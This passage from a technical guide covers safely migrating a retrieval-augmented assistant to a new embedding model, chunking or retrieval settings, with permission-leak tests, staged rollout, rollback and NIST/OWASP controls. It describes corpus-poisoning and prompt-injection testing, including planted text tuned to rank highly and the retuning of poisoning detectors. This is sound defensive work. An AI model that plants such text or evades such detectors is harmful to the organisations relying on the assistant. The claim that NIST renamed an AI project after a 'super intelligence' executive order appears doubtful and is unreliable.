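- k, the hybrid weights, the reranker and its number of candidates
- the index settings
- every similarity cut-off, including those in caches and detectors
- the language model

A record of chunking settings needs the actual values, not just the word "default", because defaults differ between products. Chen and colleagues report that Google Agent Search limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, while LlamaIndex's sentence splitter uses 1,024 with an overlap of 200. A team that changes products along with its embedding model could roughly double its chunk size without noticing.

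Elevate Consult's *AI data protection in 2026* recommends recording the embedding model's version for each vector store and linking each index rebuild to a version of the document collection. NHIMG advises versioning the embedding model, chunker, filters and reranker separately, so a team can trace a regression to one of them.

The team should run the permission tests on the baseline before building anything. A leak there needs fixing immediately, whatever happens to the migration.

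### Building the new index and comparing results

Keeping the old chunks makes the comparison easier. Their identifiers can stay the same, so a program can match old and new labels one to one. Because the chunks are unchanged, any rise in exposure must come from the new model or its settings. The team can change the chunking in a later release, but will then have to embed everything again.

The new index should hold the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues used a sample of one million passages to set limits on how much search quality would differ in the full collection of 8.8 million, but the difference fell outside those limits for one of three pairs of models. Exposure to planted text also depends on the size of the collection.

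The team runs the permission tests first, because fixing a failure may change all the later results. It then replays perhaps 2,000 recent questions through both configurations, using the current permissions of the person who asked each one. The logs from this replay can contain restricted text, so they need the same protection as the documents.

NHIMG aims for fixed questions to return similar evidence unless the documents have changed. That is too strict for an embedding upgrade, which the team makes to get better results. Replaying the fixed questions is more useful for deciding what people should inspect. A program can list the documents that only the candidate retrieves, sorted by how many employees would receive them. A reviewer can then spot files that someone shared too widely by mistake, which the permission tests can't catch.

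The team resets detector thresholds and other similarity cut-offs for the new model before the poisoning comparison, so that the comparison tests the configuration that would go live.

### Moving users in stages

The company might start by moving 5 percent of its users to the new index. Moving users rather than individual questions keeps each conversation on one index and lets the team see which users a fault affected. The first group should include people with narrow permissions, not just administrators.

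A small first stage limits the damage from a fault, but it is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If employees ask 10,000 questions a day, the first group asks about 500. With a leakage rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak on the first day is about 5 percent. The team would need about 30,000 questions, or 60 days, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

Users may not report a leak that gave them a helpful answer, so during the early stages of release the live system should check every chunk in the prompt against the source's current permissions, withhold any mismatch and alert the team. The team should also watch for increases in empty results, detector alarms and cached answers. A jump in cached answers may mean the cache's similarity cut-off is too loose for the new model.

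### Two indexes, old caches and rollbacks

Until the old index is gone, each document has at least two sets of vectors. tianpan.co's *The Third Copy* (2026) describes a hypothetical document with ten vectors. Two received new identifiers after a model upgrade, and someone copied another into a backup index for testing. A program that deletes by the original identifiers removes only seven. A safer program deletes by source document and then searches every index for anything left over.

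The new index can also miss permission changes made while it is being built. To prevent this, the system starts logging changes and deletions before it exports the documents, then applies the log to the new index once it is ready. The team then compares both indexes with the source system every day until it retires the old one.

The index and the model that embeds questions must switch together. If both models produce vectors of the same length, a database may accept questions from the wrong model without an error. When Vejendla used the new model's questions to search the old model's vectors with no adapter, the search kept 59 to 72 percent of the new model's recall on three text collections. That may be optimistic, since Zhao and colleagues kept only 46.8 percent with another pair of models and a simple adapter, though they measured recall differently. In either case, enough results would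 look sensible that users might not notice the mismatch. Storing the model's version with the index lets the program reject mismatched questions.

Caches filled by the old pipeline can invalidate the tests. A cache may return the baseline's stored answer to a test question, so the question never reaches the new index. Cached question vectors can also cause the model mismatch just described. Including the configuration's version in every cache key keeps the two pipelines' entries separate. This also matters after a rollback, because a shared cache could keep serving answers that a leaky candidate stored.

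A rollback can restore permissions that the company has withdrawn. Suppose the company switches indexes on February 1 and stops updating the old one. On February 3, a contractor changes projects and loses access to 40 documents. On February 10, users complain about poor results and the team switches back. The contractor can now read the 40 documents again.

The team should therefore keep applying every permission change and deletion to the old index until retiring it, and should repeat the label comparison before putting that index back into service. NHIMG recommends automatically restoring the previous version when performance drops, but this is safe only if the old index has current permissions. If it doesn't, the team should turn the assistant off while updating the labels.

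The extra storage and duplicate writes are good reasons to retire the old index once the team no longer needs it. Retiring it includes deleting its backups, test copies and old caches. Searching each of them for a canary document helps confirm that the deletion worked.

### Which tests each change needs

| Change | Permission tests | Poisoning tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Compare all labels and run the user matrix on every read path | Frozen and adaptive attacks, after resetting cut-offs | The rebuild can lose labels, and the new model can rank planted text higher |
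| Chunk size or overlap | Compare labels by position, with canaries at both ends of restricted parts | Planted texts of several lengths, scoring retrieval and answers | Chunks can cross permission boundaries, and the effect on poisoning depends on the attack |
| k | User matrix at the new depth, including neighbouring text, and a check of query limits | Exposure, attack success and detector false alarms | More results can reveal old label faults and bring in more planted text |
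| Hybrid weights | Keyword search and non-interference | Text that repeats the question and text tuned to vectors | Each kind of text benefits from different weights |
| Reranker | Inspect its input and the final prompt | Text written to suit rerankers | It may receive forbidden text, and it can't tell whether a relevant claim is true |
| Index parameters | Users with very little access | Exposure on the full collection | The search may miss permitted chunks or find more planted ones |
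| Cache | Two users asking the same question, and withdrawn access | Repeat a poisoned question after deleting the planted text | A stored answer can outlast both a permission and a document |

It is easy to forget to retest detectors after changing k, the number of documents retrieved per question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a detector that examines which words in the retrieved documents influence the answer. With five documents per question, its false alarm rate was 13 percent. With the same thresholds, the rate rose to 58 percent at ten documents and 85 percent at 20. The time per question also grew from 4 to 50 seconds. A team that raised k to 20 without retuning the detector would probably have to switch it off.

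Adding a reranker doesn't always improve security. Sung and colleagues tried one that favours variety among the results, and exposure to their planted documents stayed the same.

### Release rules

A candidate that returns any forbidden chunk shouldn't go live, even if the baseline leaks the same chunk. In that case, both need the fix. A team facing a retirement deadline can leave the affected folder out of the new index and release the rest. Employees will then have to open those documents in the original system, which is inconvenient but usually less harmful than a leak.

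For poisoning, the team compares the measured rise in exposure with the margin it set beforehand. With a margin of 5 points, the candidate in the earlier example doesn't pass, because the confidence interval for its rise extends to 14.6 points. The team can run more probes, reduce the exposure, or ask a named manager to accept the risk in writing. The written acceptance should state the measured rise, the subjects it affects, any temporary protection and a review date, because without a review date the exception is likely to become the next baseline.

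NHIMG notes that some teams keep separate baselines for safety, usefulness and access control, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. In a single combined score, better answers could offset a leak.

The team also needs to decide what to do about missing tests. For example, if nobody has tested lookups by document number, the team should test them, turn them off, or have the same manager accept that they are untested.

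### The cost of testing, and when to test less

Most of the cost is people's time, because someone has to build adaptive attacks, investigate mismatched labels and read uncertain answers. Computer time is a small part. With 100 canaries, four test users and six read paths, the permission matrix takes 2,400 searches. Running five attack families of 530 probes each on both configurations takes 5,300 questions, or a little over seven hours at five seconds per answer if the questions run one after another.

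The best evidence for testing less after small changes comes from Pereira and colleagues, who found no consistent effect from switching between 512-token and 768-token chunks. Chunking also wasn't part of any of the strongest interactions they report. A team making a similar change could reasonably skip new adaptive attacks but would still have to compare the labels.

The same study gives reasons for caution about other settings. The interaction between retriever and retrieval depth had an average coefficient of 5.6 percentage points of attack success, so the effect of raising k depended on the retriever. The averages ignore the sign of each coefficient, so random variation inflates them instead of cancelling out. However, the results by dataset and retriever also show that the effect of depth varies between combinations.

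Testing every combination is impractical, since seven settings with three values each give 2,187 combinations. The team should instead test the exact combination it plans to release. If one engineer raises k while another changes the hybrid weights, passing tests for each change separately don't show that the changes are safe together.

A sensible compromise is to run the label comparison, user matrix and frozen attack set after every change. The team would add adaptive attacks after changing the embedding model, the type of retriever, the chunking program or the reranker, and at least a few times a year to catch the combined effect of smaller changes. NHIMG recommends stricter checks for assistants that handle internal knowledge or influence decisions about customers, and says there is no universal standard for how much drift is acceptable. There seems to be no study of how many regressions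 a shorter set of tests would miss.

### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official rules on changes come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. It covers information systems in general, and several of its controls apply to a migration:

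| Control | Requirement |
|---|---|
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier configurations to support rollback |
| CM-3(2) | Test, validate and document changes before finalizing them |
| CM-4 | Analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it |
| CM-4(1) | Analyse the change in a separate test environment |
| CM-4(2) | After the change, verify that the affected controls still work |
| SA-11 | Require developers to test the system and correct the flaws they find |

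NIST warns in its discussion of SA-11 that upgrading or replacing components "may adversely affect previously implemented controls". Replacing an embedding model is one such change, and the testing control, CM-3(2), explicitly includes configuration settings.

The controls still leave organizations considerable choice. An organization decides which types of change need formal approval, so it could leave out changes to k. SA-11 lets it choose from unit, integration, system and regression testing. Open Security Architecture lists the separate test environment only for high-impact systems, and verification after a change only for moderate- and high-impact ones. The rollback control mentions software, configuration files and records, but not the risk of outdated permissions in a restored index.

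NIST is adapting the catalogue for AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed it on October 20, 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". One of the five planned sets of controls covers assistants based on language models, the closest match to RAG. So far, the project lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion draft of an outline for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026).

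OWASP's voluntary guidance, *AI security testing*, is more specific about RAG. It tells testers to query the index directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with the source system's permissions. A retriever fails if it returns unauthorized chunks, even if the language model does not use them. Testers must also confirm that deletions and new restrictions reach the index and caches, and report which retrieval configurations they tested. An untested route for adding documents counts as a finding. Its procedure for prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input) calls for testing regularly and "at least before deployment", using the same configuration as the live system. If a team treats each new retrieval configuration as a deployment, that rule covers changes to the embedding model, chunking and k.

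OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 testable security requirements. Version 1.0 has one chapter on managing changes to models and another on memory, embeddings and vector databases. OWASP recommends at least the second of the standard's three levels for most live systems, and suggests that customers cite individual requirements when they evaluate suppliers.
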